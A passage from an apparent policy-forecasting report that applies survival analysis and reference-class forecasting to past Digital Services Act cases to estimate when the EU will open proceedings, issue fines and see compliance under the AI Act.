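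### The calculation for the Digital Services Act

The table shows the age of each proceeding when it ended or led to a fine. If neither had happened by 6 November 2026, when the European Commission last updated its log, the table shows the proceeding's age on that date.

| Proceeding | Months since opening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 3.4 | Ended by commitments |
| Temu | 18.9 | Fine |
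| X, opened December 2023 | 23.6 | Fine |
| AliExpress | 28.2 | Fine |
| TikTok, opened December 2024 | 22.6 | No fine yet |
| Meta, opened May 2024 | 29.7 | No fine yet |
| Meta, opened April 2024 | 30.2 | No fine yet |
| TikTok, opened February 2024 | 32.6 | No fine yet |
| Four pornography sites | 17.3 each | No fine yet |
| X over Grok, Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com | 0.5 to 9.3 | No fine yet |

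Temu was fined 18.9 months into its case. Seven cases, including Temu's, had lasted that long, so the estimated share without a fine falls to six sevenths. The count at 23.6 months also excludes TikTok's December 2024 case, which is not yet that old.

| Months since opening | Fine | Cases that had lasted that long | Share without a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 | Temu | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 23.6 | X | 5 | 86% × 4/5 = 69% |
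| 28.2 | AliExpress | 4 | 69% × 3/4 = 51% |

The median is the time at which the share without a fine falls to 50 percent or less. It has not fallen that far, so the estimated median is more than 28 months, but how much more is unknown. The oldest open case is 32.6 months old, and under Kaplan and Meier's rule the share without a fine beyond that age could be anywhere between zero and 51 percent. An average would be even harder to estimate because it depends on how long the slowest cases take, which is why the encyclopedia article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends the median for this kind of data.

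The same figures can update the forecast for a case already under way. If a case has no fine after 19 months, the chance that it will still have none after 28.2 months is 51 divided by 86, or 60 percent. The chance of a fine in those nine months is therefore about 40 percent.

These results depend on using the first fine as the event being timed, and that fine does not always close a case. X's fine covered only part of a wider investigation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Temu was fined for poor risk assessment (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). Less than six months later, the Commission issued new preliminary findings on Temu's measures to reduce those risks (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

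According to Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026), AliExpress was fined 13 months after its commitments on part of the case became binding, and the fine covered conduct until at least June 2025. The estimated median falls to about 24 months if we measure the time to the first binding decision of any kind, including such partial commitments. Forecasters should therefore specify which of these events they are predicting.

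The method also assumes that the open cases would have developed like the others. Kaplan and Meier warn that this "deserves careful scrutiny". The Commission's cases are open mainly because it started them recently, which is not a problem in itself. But if its investigators have become faster with practice, an estimate based on the early cases will be too long for the later ones.

### Cases that end in commitments

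The calculation so far treats TikTok Lite as an open case that dropped out of the count after 3.4 months. But TikTok's commitments closed the case, so no fine will follow unless it breaks them. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) discusses the same problem in medicine, where a patient may die of something other than the disease under study. According to *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, the Kaplan-Meier method then overestimates how many patients will die of the disease.

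Counting the two outcomes separately solves this. The share of cases fined is a running total, to which each fine adds *d*/*r* times the share that had neither outcome just beforehand. TikTok Lite's case ended in commitments after 3.4 months. Fifteen cases lasted at least that long, so commitments account for one fifteenth, or 7 percent. That left 93 percent with neither outcome when the Commission fined Temu. At that point *d*/*r* was one seventh, so the fine adds 13 percentage points. The later rows are calculated in the same way.

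| Months since opening | Fined | Ended by commitments | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0% | 7% | 93% |
| 18.9 | 13% | 7% | 80% |
| 23.6 | 29% | 7% | 64% |
| 28.2 | 45% | 7% | 48% |

The chance of a fine within 28 months is therefore about 45 percent, compared with 49 percent in the simpler calculation. The difference is small because only one case has fully ended with commitments, but it will grow if more firms settle. The median time to either a fine or commitments is 28 months.

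### How much a few cases can tell us

All these percentages come from three fines, so they are very uncertain. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* gives a standard formula for the uncertainty, named after the statistician Major Greenwood:

variance of *S*(*t*) = *S*(*t*)² × the sum of *d* / (*r* × (*r* − *d*)) for every event up to *t*

At 28.2 months the sum is 1/42 + 1/20 + 1/12, or 0.157, and the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 20 percentage points. The article recommends a 95 percent confidence interval that works better in small samples. Its limits are *S* raised to the power exp(±1.96 × *s* / (*S* × ln *S*)), where *s* is the standard error. For the share of cases without a fine after 28 months, the interval runs from 12 to 81 percent. The corresponding 95 percent interval for the median starts at 19 months and has no upper limit.

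Much larger samples also leave considerable uncertainty. In the article's example, 88 of 138 men with liver disease died during the study. The estimated median survival was 4.3 years, with an interval from 3.0 to 5.4.

A simpler rule needs no statistics software. If the next case resembles three finished ones, it is equally likely to be the shortest, second shortest, third shortest or longest of the four. It therefore has a one in four chance of taking longer than all three, and the same chance of being quicker than all three. That leaves only a one in two chance that it will fall between the shortest and longest past cases. A forecaster would need nine finished cases to raise that chance to 80 percent.

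This rule leaves out cases that are still open. Three of the Commission's open proceedings have already run longer than AliExpress's without a fine, so the chance that a new case will go more than 28 months without one is closer to a half than a quarter.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate can also be badly wrong when only one or two cases are old enough to count. At the end of 2025, X's case was the only one that had lasted 23.6 months, and the Commission had just fined X. The formula would have put the share of cases without a fine at 1 − 1/1, or zero, implying that every case leads to a fine within two years. AliExpress's case then took 28 months, and three others are still open after more than 29. A forecaster should give little weight to any part of the curve based on fewer than about five cases, including the last step in the current calculation.

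### Choosing comparable cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to predict how long something will take. The "inside view" is based on the details of the project, such as its tasks and staff. The "outside view" is based on how long similar projects took, and leaves out most of these details.

Kahneman illustrated the difference with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, a story retold in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, was asked about similar teams and recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Like the expert's answer, a forecast of fines needs to cover both how often the event happens and how long it takes when it does.

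Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, developed the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes it in three steps. City planners estimating the cost of a new subway would collect data on comparable subways, work out the distribution of their cost overruns, and compare their own project with it. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), this usually moves the original best guess towards the average of past projects and widens the range around it.

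Some evidence suggests that the outside view helps. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* cites research in which people made significantly more accurate forecasts after answering simple questions about comparable cases. The American Planning Association endorsed Flyvbjerg's method in 2005, though that doesn't show the method is accurate. Much of the case for the method comes from Flyvbjerg and his co-authors and concerns costs and passenger numbers more than legal delays.

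*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) provides a separate check by comparing experts' sales growth predictions for two firms with the records of similar companies. For the manufacturer 3M, the two approaches gave similar answers. For Amazon, only about one in ten comparable companies had grown as fast as the most optimistic expert predicted. That prediction was unusual but not necessarily wrong, since Amazon was an unusual company.

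Banks' forecasts of their own compliance with the risk-data principles are a closer comparison. They were far too optimistic before the deadline and again in 2019, when a forecast based on the banks' earlier delays would have been much more accurate.

### Whether different laws can be pooled

One objection is that laws differ too much for delays under one to predict delays under another. A privacy regulator in Dublin and an AI regulator in Brussels, for example, have different powers, staff and opponents. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) acknowledges that comparable cases are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent. If an AI system caused a disaster, a regulator might act within days, much sooner than an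 average of past cases would predict.

The objection is weaker if the forecaster chooses comparable cases for each stage instead of using one law as the model for everything. For example, the forecaster could use the Digital Services Act for the Commission's decisions, banks' data projects for tracing training data, and the GDPR for appeals.

Narrowing the comparison leaves fewer cases to forecast from. Researchers who study sales growth have enough records to be selective. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) starts with 109,792 candidate records and keeps 1,073 that resemble Amazon on several measures. If a forecaster kept only the Commission proceedings against American firms over risk assessments, almost none of the 16 would be left.

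A compromise is to take a weighted average of the forecasts from several groups of cases. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of a fine within two years of a case opening. Cases under the Digital Services Act suggest 29 percent. Large cross-border GDPR cases have been much slower, so the forecaster puts their figure at 5 percent. With weights of 70 and 30 percent, the combined chance is about 22 percent. The weights are a matter of judgement, but writing them down lets someone who disagrees try others and see how much the forecast changes.

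### Combining the stages

Once each stage has a range, the forecaster has to combine the ranges, and adding up the extremes would ignore how unlikely they are to occur together. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to open a case 4, 8 or 12 months after its powers begin, and equally likely to decide it 20, 28 or 36 months later. If the two delays are independent, the nine combinations are equally likely and give totals from 24 to 48 months, with a median of 36. The 48-month total has only a one in nine chance, because it requires the longest delay at both stages.

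That assumes the stages are independent. A regulator with too few staff may be slow at both, and if a long delay at one stage always came with a long delay at the other, the chance of a 48-month delay would rise to one in three. With more stages, a computer can draw a random value for each stage, add them up, and repeat this several thousand times. The forecaster can then report the middle total and a range that contains 80 percent of the totals.

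When a regulator has several cases open, a forecast of the first fine under a law has to combine their chances, because any of them could produce it. If each of five cases has a 13 percent chance of a fine within 19 months, the chance of at least one fine in that time is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the same investigators may work on all five cases and a staff shortage would delay them all.

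The last adjustment accounts for the chance that legislators will postpone the law, as they did with deadlines in two of the six laws compared earlier. With so few cases, a common correction is Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of postponements and two to the number of laws. That gives three in eight, or 38 percent, close to the starting figure of one in three for laws that do not yet apply.

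When legislators might postpone a deadline, it is better to make one forecast for each outcome and weight the two by their probabilities. Suppose a firm has a 60 percent chance of complying by the end of 2028 if the deadline holds and a 10 percent chance if legislators postpone it. With a one in three chance of postponement, the overall chance is two thirds of 60 percent plus one third of 10 percent, or about 43 percent. It would be a mistake to multiply the one in three chance by a 12-month postponement and move every date by four months, because the deadline will probably either stay where it is or move by much more than that.

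Postponing a deadline can delay compliance by less than the length of the postponement. The firm that would have finished its system on 1 August 2028, five months late, would have until 1 March 2029 if legislators postponed the deadline by a year. Waiting until then would delay its compliance by only seven months. Late guidance also makes postponement more likely, as it did for the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a forecaster who expects late guidance should assign a higher probability to postponement.

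## What past delays imply for the EU AI Act

By mid-2028, developers of general-purpose AI models will probably have published nearly all the training summaries they owe. The European Commission will probably not fine any of them until about a year later. Copyright holders will have to wait longer for summaries they can use, and most firms with high-risk systems are unlikely to have working safeguards before the 2030s.

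The table gives three dates for each event. The chance that the event happens by the early date is 10 percent, by the middle date 50 percent and by the late date 90 percent. All the dates are judgements that start from past cases.

| Event | Early | Middle | Late | Past cases used | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission opens formal proceedings against a model provider | Dec 2026 | Jan 2027 | Dec 2027 | Requests and proceedings under the DSA | Earlier, because of Bloomberg's report |
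| Commission first fines a model provider | May 2028 | Jun 2029 | Early 2032 | DSA fines, and Ireland's Meta case for the late date | Three months earlier, because any of 30 companies could be first |
| 95% of models that need a training summary have one | Jul 2027 | Jun 2028 | Dec 2030 | The ICO's letters to British websites | Later, because new models keep joining the count |
| 90% of older models still on offer have a summary | Aug 2027 | Mar 2028 | Dec 2029 | Newer models in August 2026 | None for the share on time, then several months to catch up |
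| Most new summaries from large developers are detailed enough for rights holders | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 | 2034 | Reject buttons on cookie banners | Almost a year earlier, because there are few firms and one regulator |
| High-risk duties work in most covered firms, for uses such as hiring | Jul 2029 | Dec 2031 | Dec 2035 | Payment authentication and banks' risk data | Late date extended, because most firms have no permanent supervisor |

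### When proceedings will open

The DSA offers a rough guide to how often a request for information leads to a case. The European Commission's log shows that 23 services received a public request. The Commission opened proceedings against four of them within six months of the first request and against nine (39 percent) within a year.

The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies between August and October 2026, which alone would make a case against at least one of them likely by late 2027. Bloomberg reported that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, which moves the median estimate for the first case earlier, to the end of January 2027.

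Formal proceedings could still be delayed because the AI Office has other ways to put pressure on a company. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests access to a model or demands changes. If OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate, the Commission may decide it does not need formal proceedings yet.

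### The first fine

If the Commission opens proceedings in mid-January 2027 and they last as long as one of the three DSA cases that have led to fines, the decision will come in August 2028 (Temu), January 2029 (X) or May 2029 (AliExpress). Those were the fastest cases, and several others are still open, so a decision could come well after May 2029.

The method that counts open cases and commitments gives the chance of a fine in a single case. If the Commission opens two cases, the chance of at least one fine depends on how closely the cases are linked. If they are independent, the chance within 28 months is 1 − (1 − 0.45)², or about 70 percent. If they always have the same outcome, it stays at 45 percent. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the same legal question and occupy the same small team, so the last column shows the average of the two figures.

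| Months since opening | Date | Fine in one case | At least one fine in two independent cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 | August 2028 | 13% | 25% | 19% |
| 23.6 | January 2029 | 29% | 50% | 40% |
| 28.2 | May 2029 | 45% | 70% | 58% |

The cases may also open later. A reasonable set of weights is 60 percent for January 2027, 30 percent for July 2027 and 10 percent for January 2028. By late May 2029, cases opened in July 2027 would be 22 months old, with a 19 percent chance of a fine, and cases opened in 2028 would be too young to have produced one. The overall chance by then is

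0.6 × 58% + 0.3 × 19% + 0.1 × 0% = about 40%

By the end of 2029, cases opened in January 2027 would be older than any DSA case so far. If their chance of a fine has risen to 70 percent by then, which is a guess, the overall chance of a fine is 61 percent. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent around September 2029. The same calculation gives an 11 percent chance by August 2028, which is close to the chance used to define the early date.

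These figures cover only the two expected cases, but the first fine could come from a different case. A missing training summary is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company separately for withholding information, misleading investigators or obstructing tests of its model. Ofcom's first fine under the Online Safety Act was for unanswered requests. Making both dates three months earlier to allow for such cases gives May 2028 and June 2029. On these assumptions, the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is about 30 percent.

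The DSA record is too short to provide a late date, so this one comes from Ireland's regulator, which took 55 months to fine Meta over personalised adverts. A case that opened in July 2027 and took as long would end in February 2032. The calculation uses only three fines, so the middle date could easily be wrong by a year or more.

Even after a fine, a company needs time to change what it does. The European Commission (2026) gave Temu three months to submit an action plan. The national regulators' board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide. Temu's interim assessment adds four months, so the first evidence of results should come nine months after the fine. For a fine in June 2029, that would be March 2030. An appeal could leave the fine itself in dispute until 2033, if the courts took as long as Luxembourg's did with Amazon.

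### If the companies offer commitments

A provider can end a case sooner by promising to fix the problem. Christoph notes that if a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets companies settle without a formal finding that they broke the law.

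| DSA commitments | Months from opening | Equivalent date for a case opened in mid-January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards | 3.5 | End of April 2027 |
| AliExpress, part of the case | 15 | April 2028 |
| TikTok, part of the case | 21.5 | End of October 2028 |
| Meta, part of the case | 31 | August 2029 |

Commitments do not always save much time. The Commission opened its X and TikTok cases two months apart, and it accepted TikTok's second set of commitments on the same day that it fined X. National Law Review contrasts X's case, in which there was no mention of commitments, with one that ended in them.

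The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic seem well suited to a quick settlement. A company can isolate its test environments better without giving up a product or revenue, and OpenAI says it has already begun doing so. A settlement would also let both sides avoid the risk of losing in court over whether the Act covers testing. But a company confident that the Act does not apply has little reason to accept binding obligations under it.

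If there is a one in three chance that commitments end both cases before any fine, the chance of a fine from them by late May 2029 falls from 40 to about 27 percent, and the date by which a fine is as likely as not moves beyond 2029. A likely settlement is therefore a reason to forecast a later first fine but an earlier first change in conduct. The company would still be under some pressure after settling, because the European Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

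### Reasons to expect faster enforcement

The AI Office supervises a few dozen providers, so it can contact each one directly, as the ICO did with British websites. It also doesn't have to negotiate draft decisions with regulators in other countries, which delayed the GDPR case against Meta by years.

The Commission can obtain evidence that privacy regulators rarely had. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Since August, providers have had to grant access on request, and the Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. Its procedural rules should also prevent some disputes over confidential documents, because a provider's outside lawyers can normally see the whole file under a duty of secrecy, without the Commission first having to negotiate every redaction.

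Investigators can compare a company's conduct with the code of practice. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more requests for information. California law already requires developers to summarise their training data and publish safety frameworks, so they can reuse some of that work in the EU. But several posted their California summaries months before their EU ones, so having the material ready isn't always enough.

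The Commission has more practice at enforcement than it had in 2023. In June 2026 a senior official said that it planned monthly enforcement actions under the DSA (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026, *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*). The Commission's log lists seven further steps in its cases between then and early November, including a fine and three sets of preliminary findings, though none came in August or September. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights also advocate strong enforcement by the AI Office, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

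### Reasons to expect slower enforcement

The biggest obstacle to a fine over the summer's incidents is the dispute about whether the Act covers a model in testing. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases, but other lawyers disagree. The Commission will have to prepare a decision that can survive a challenge on this point, so the case is likely to take longer than one where everyone accepts that the Act applies.

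Staffing could matter almost as much. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported a month later that the office would add 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety, the safety staff would total 78. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments also gave the office more to do, including supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

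Trade pressure is harder to assess. US President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google about $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (The Next Web). Most leading AI developers are American, and the AI Office's powers are likely to add to the tension, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

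So far the pressure has not stopped enforcement. IAI, an Italian research institute, counted the documents the Commission produced under the Digital Markets Act. The monthly average rose from 3.44 before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to 4.05 afterwards. But the mix of documents changed in ways that IAI considers important for enforcement, so the Commission could still have become more cautious about binding decisions. Unlike a request for information, a fine requires a political decision, so it is the step that a trade dispute is most likely to delay.

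The factors that shorten delays mostly affect documents, while those that lengthen them mostly affect fines. There are few providers and they have a ready-made code, so they can publish a missing summary quickly, whatever happens in a trade dispute. The Commission's greater experience should bring the first fine sooner, but the disputed scope should delay it. There is too little evidence to say which effect is stronger, so the forecast assumes they cancel out.

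### Cases that last longer than the models

Suppose a developer releases a new leading model every six months, and the Commission opens a case about one of them in January 2027. If the case takes two years, the developer will have released about four more models by the decision, and few people may still be using the one investigated.

The Commission could still impose a fine, because the limitation period is at least five years. But an order to correct the old model would achieve little if the developer had already withdrawn it. A decision about the developer's practices would stay relevant for longer. If the Commission found that a company kept its test environments too open, for example, the finding would matter just as much for the next model.

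Each new model also needs its own training summary, unless it is a minor variation on an earlier one. This makes it difficult for the industry ever to reach full compliance. Once releases and publications settle into a steady rhythm, the number of models without a summary is

models missing a summary = new models per month × months taken to publish

If developers release ten models a month and take three months to publish each summary, 30 models will lack a summary at any given time. With 200 models on the market, the compliance rate would stay at 85 percent, even though every developer eventually publishes. To reach 95 percent, developers would have to cut the delay to one month.

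Replacing models quickly also has an advantage, because an AI developer can start keeping better records with its next training run, while a bank has to repair data that it collected over decades. Once a developer has written a good summary for one model, the summary for the next should take less work. Developers could therefore improve faster than banks did if they have an incentive to.

### Training summaries

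About 60 percent of the models that need a training summary have one, depending on how one counts. The ICO's campaign is the closest precedent for the effect of direct contact. After about 11 months, 98 percent of Britain's top 1,000 websites were passing its checks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, so at the same pace nearly all the required summaries would be published by July 2027.

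That date is the early estimate because websites did not have to repeat the work every few months. The duty will also extend to older models in August 2027. Another year allows for the repeated work and the additional models, although the most widely used models will probably have summaries well before then.

#### Older models in August 2027

About two thirds of older models will probably have a summary by the deadline. About the same share of newer models had one in the week after the AI Office gained its powers, and providers of older models could be fined from the first day after their deadline. Microsoft has already published at least 12 of these summaries.

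No new models can join this group, and models leave it when developers withdraw them, so the rate should then climb faster than it has for newer models. The remaining problem is poor records, because a developer that trained a model in 2023 may no longer know exactly which websites it copied, just as banks could not trace figures through systems they had bought years earlier. This is why the late date is more than two years after the deadline.

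#### Summaries that rights holders can use

A novelist or newspaper needs to know whether a developer copied a particular website or collection of books. A summary is detailed enough for this purpose if it lists the main websites the developer copied, the editions of any public archives it used and the names of its crawlers. Leading developers' current summaries generally leave out some or all of these details.

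European websites took roughly four to six and a half years before more than half of their cookie banners offered a reject button on the first page. A similar delay for the AI Act, counted from August 2025, would end between August 2029 and early 2032, with a midpoint in late 2030. Early 2030 is a more reasonable middle date, because the AI Office has far fewer firms to supervise and an official form already asks for much of the information.

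Specific orders could make this happen much sooner, as they did with French cookie banners. But a developer that names its sources may help copyright holders sue it, which could cost much more than adding a reject button. Some developers will therefore probably disclose the details only if the AI Office or a court forces them to.

Even a complete list of training data may not be enough to hold a developer to account. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that rules about the contents of datasets leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped them. For example, a newspaper could learn that a developer copied its website, but not why the developer thought it was entitled to.

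### High-risk systems

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027. If most firms adapt as quickly as they did to payment authentication, which took about 19 months from the original deadline, they will comply by around July 2029. But high-risk systems need risk management, good data and human oversight, which are closer to banks' risk-data principles than to a single step in a payment. Most banks were largely compliant with those principles 77 months after the deadline. With the same delay, most firms would be largely compliant with the high-risk duties in May 2034.

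December 2031 is the midpoint between the early and late dates. The late date is later than the banks' experience suggests because many employers and software makers have no regulator permanently supervising them. New York's hiring law also shows that regulators may not know which firms a law covers. A forecast of when "most covered firms" will comply will be hard to check unless the authorities count those firms.

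Another postponement is possible. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes a proposal under which these duties could have started six months after a Commission decision, and no later than December 2027. Legislators instead made December 2027 the fixed start date. If the standards are still unfinished in mid-2027, firms will again have to choose between building early and waiting for another amendment.

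Because the Act exempts existing products, the compliance rate could overstate the share of systems in use that meet its requirements. An employer using unchanged software from before December 2027 would not count as covered, so the figures would leave out its software.

### What others expected

Officials have underestimated how long cases take. In June 2024 Gerard de Graaf, the Commission's technology envoy in San Francisco, told Euronews that DSA investigations "could take months, but not years". Six proceedings were open at the time. TikTok Lite's ended within two months, but the fines on X and AliExpress came 18 and 25 months after the interview, and the other three proceedings are still at least partly open. Officials' statements that AI cases will be quick should therefore have little effect on the forecast.

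Lawyers and researchers have mostly avoided predicting dates. Wilson Sonsini wrote in August 2026 that it was difficult to predict how the AI Office would use its powers. In May, Christoph noted that none of the Commission's early DSA proceedings had led to a fine in the first year, and suggested that the AI Office might begin with information requests around August. The office began with such requests three weeks after its powers took effect.

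Experts disagree about which breach will come first. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office would probably begin with issues such as safety and security. The office's questions to the most advanced developers have borne this out. But an article on the DSA from the DSA Observatory, a research project, calls the Temu and AliExpress cases "low-hanging regulatory fruit" because consumer protection is easier to define than rights such as human dignity. The AI Office could likewise open its first case over safety but impose its first fine for something simpler, such as a missing summary.

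Forecasting platforms have asked about steps that come before a fine. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* put the chance of action against a leading AI developer that year at 63 percent. A formal request for information counted as enforcement action, so the answer appears to be yes. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) gave a 35 percent chance that the Commission would designate a model as having systemic risk by the end of that year. Neither forecast helps much with predicting the date of a fine, which requires a contested case to conclude.

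### Signs that should move the dates

| Forecast | Signs that it will happen sooner | Signs that it will happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings | The Commission tells OpenAI or Anthropic that their replies are inadequate | No case by the end of March 2027, or an official statement that the Act does not cover testing |
| First fine | Preliminary findings before November 2027, or a company that refuses to answer questions | No preliminary findings by mid-2028, binding commitments, or a trade deal that covers AI rules |
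| Nearly all models have summaries | A case against a developer that has published none | More than a third of models still missing one in mid-2027 |
| Older models | Many summaries or withdrawals in spring 2027 | A proposal to move the August 2027 date |
| Usable summaries | An order to list the websites a developer copied | The AI Office accepts summaries with parts of the form left blank |
| High-risk duties | Finished standards before mid-2027 | A new proposal to postpone, or authorities still missing in many countries |

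Preliminary findings would be the most informative sign of a coming first fine. In the three DSA cases that led to fines, the Commission issued preliminary findings about 7, 9 and 15 months after opening the case. At that pace, the first findings against an AI developer would arrive between August 2027 and April 2028. The fines followed 10 to 17 months after the findings, so findings in October 2027 would point to a fine between August 2028 and March 2029. Findings would not guarantee a fine, however. TikTok received preliminary findings in May 2025 and had still not been fined 18 months later.
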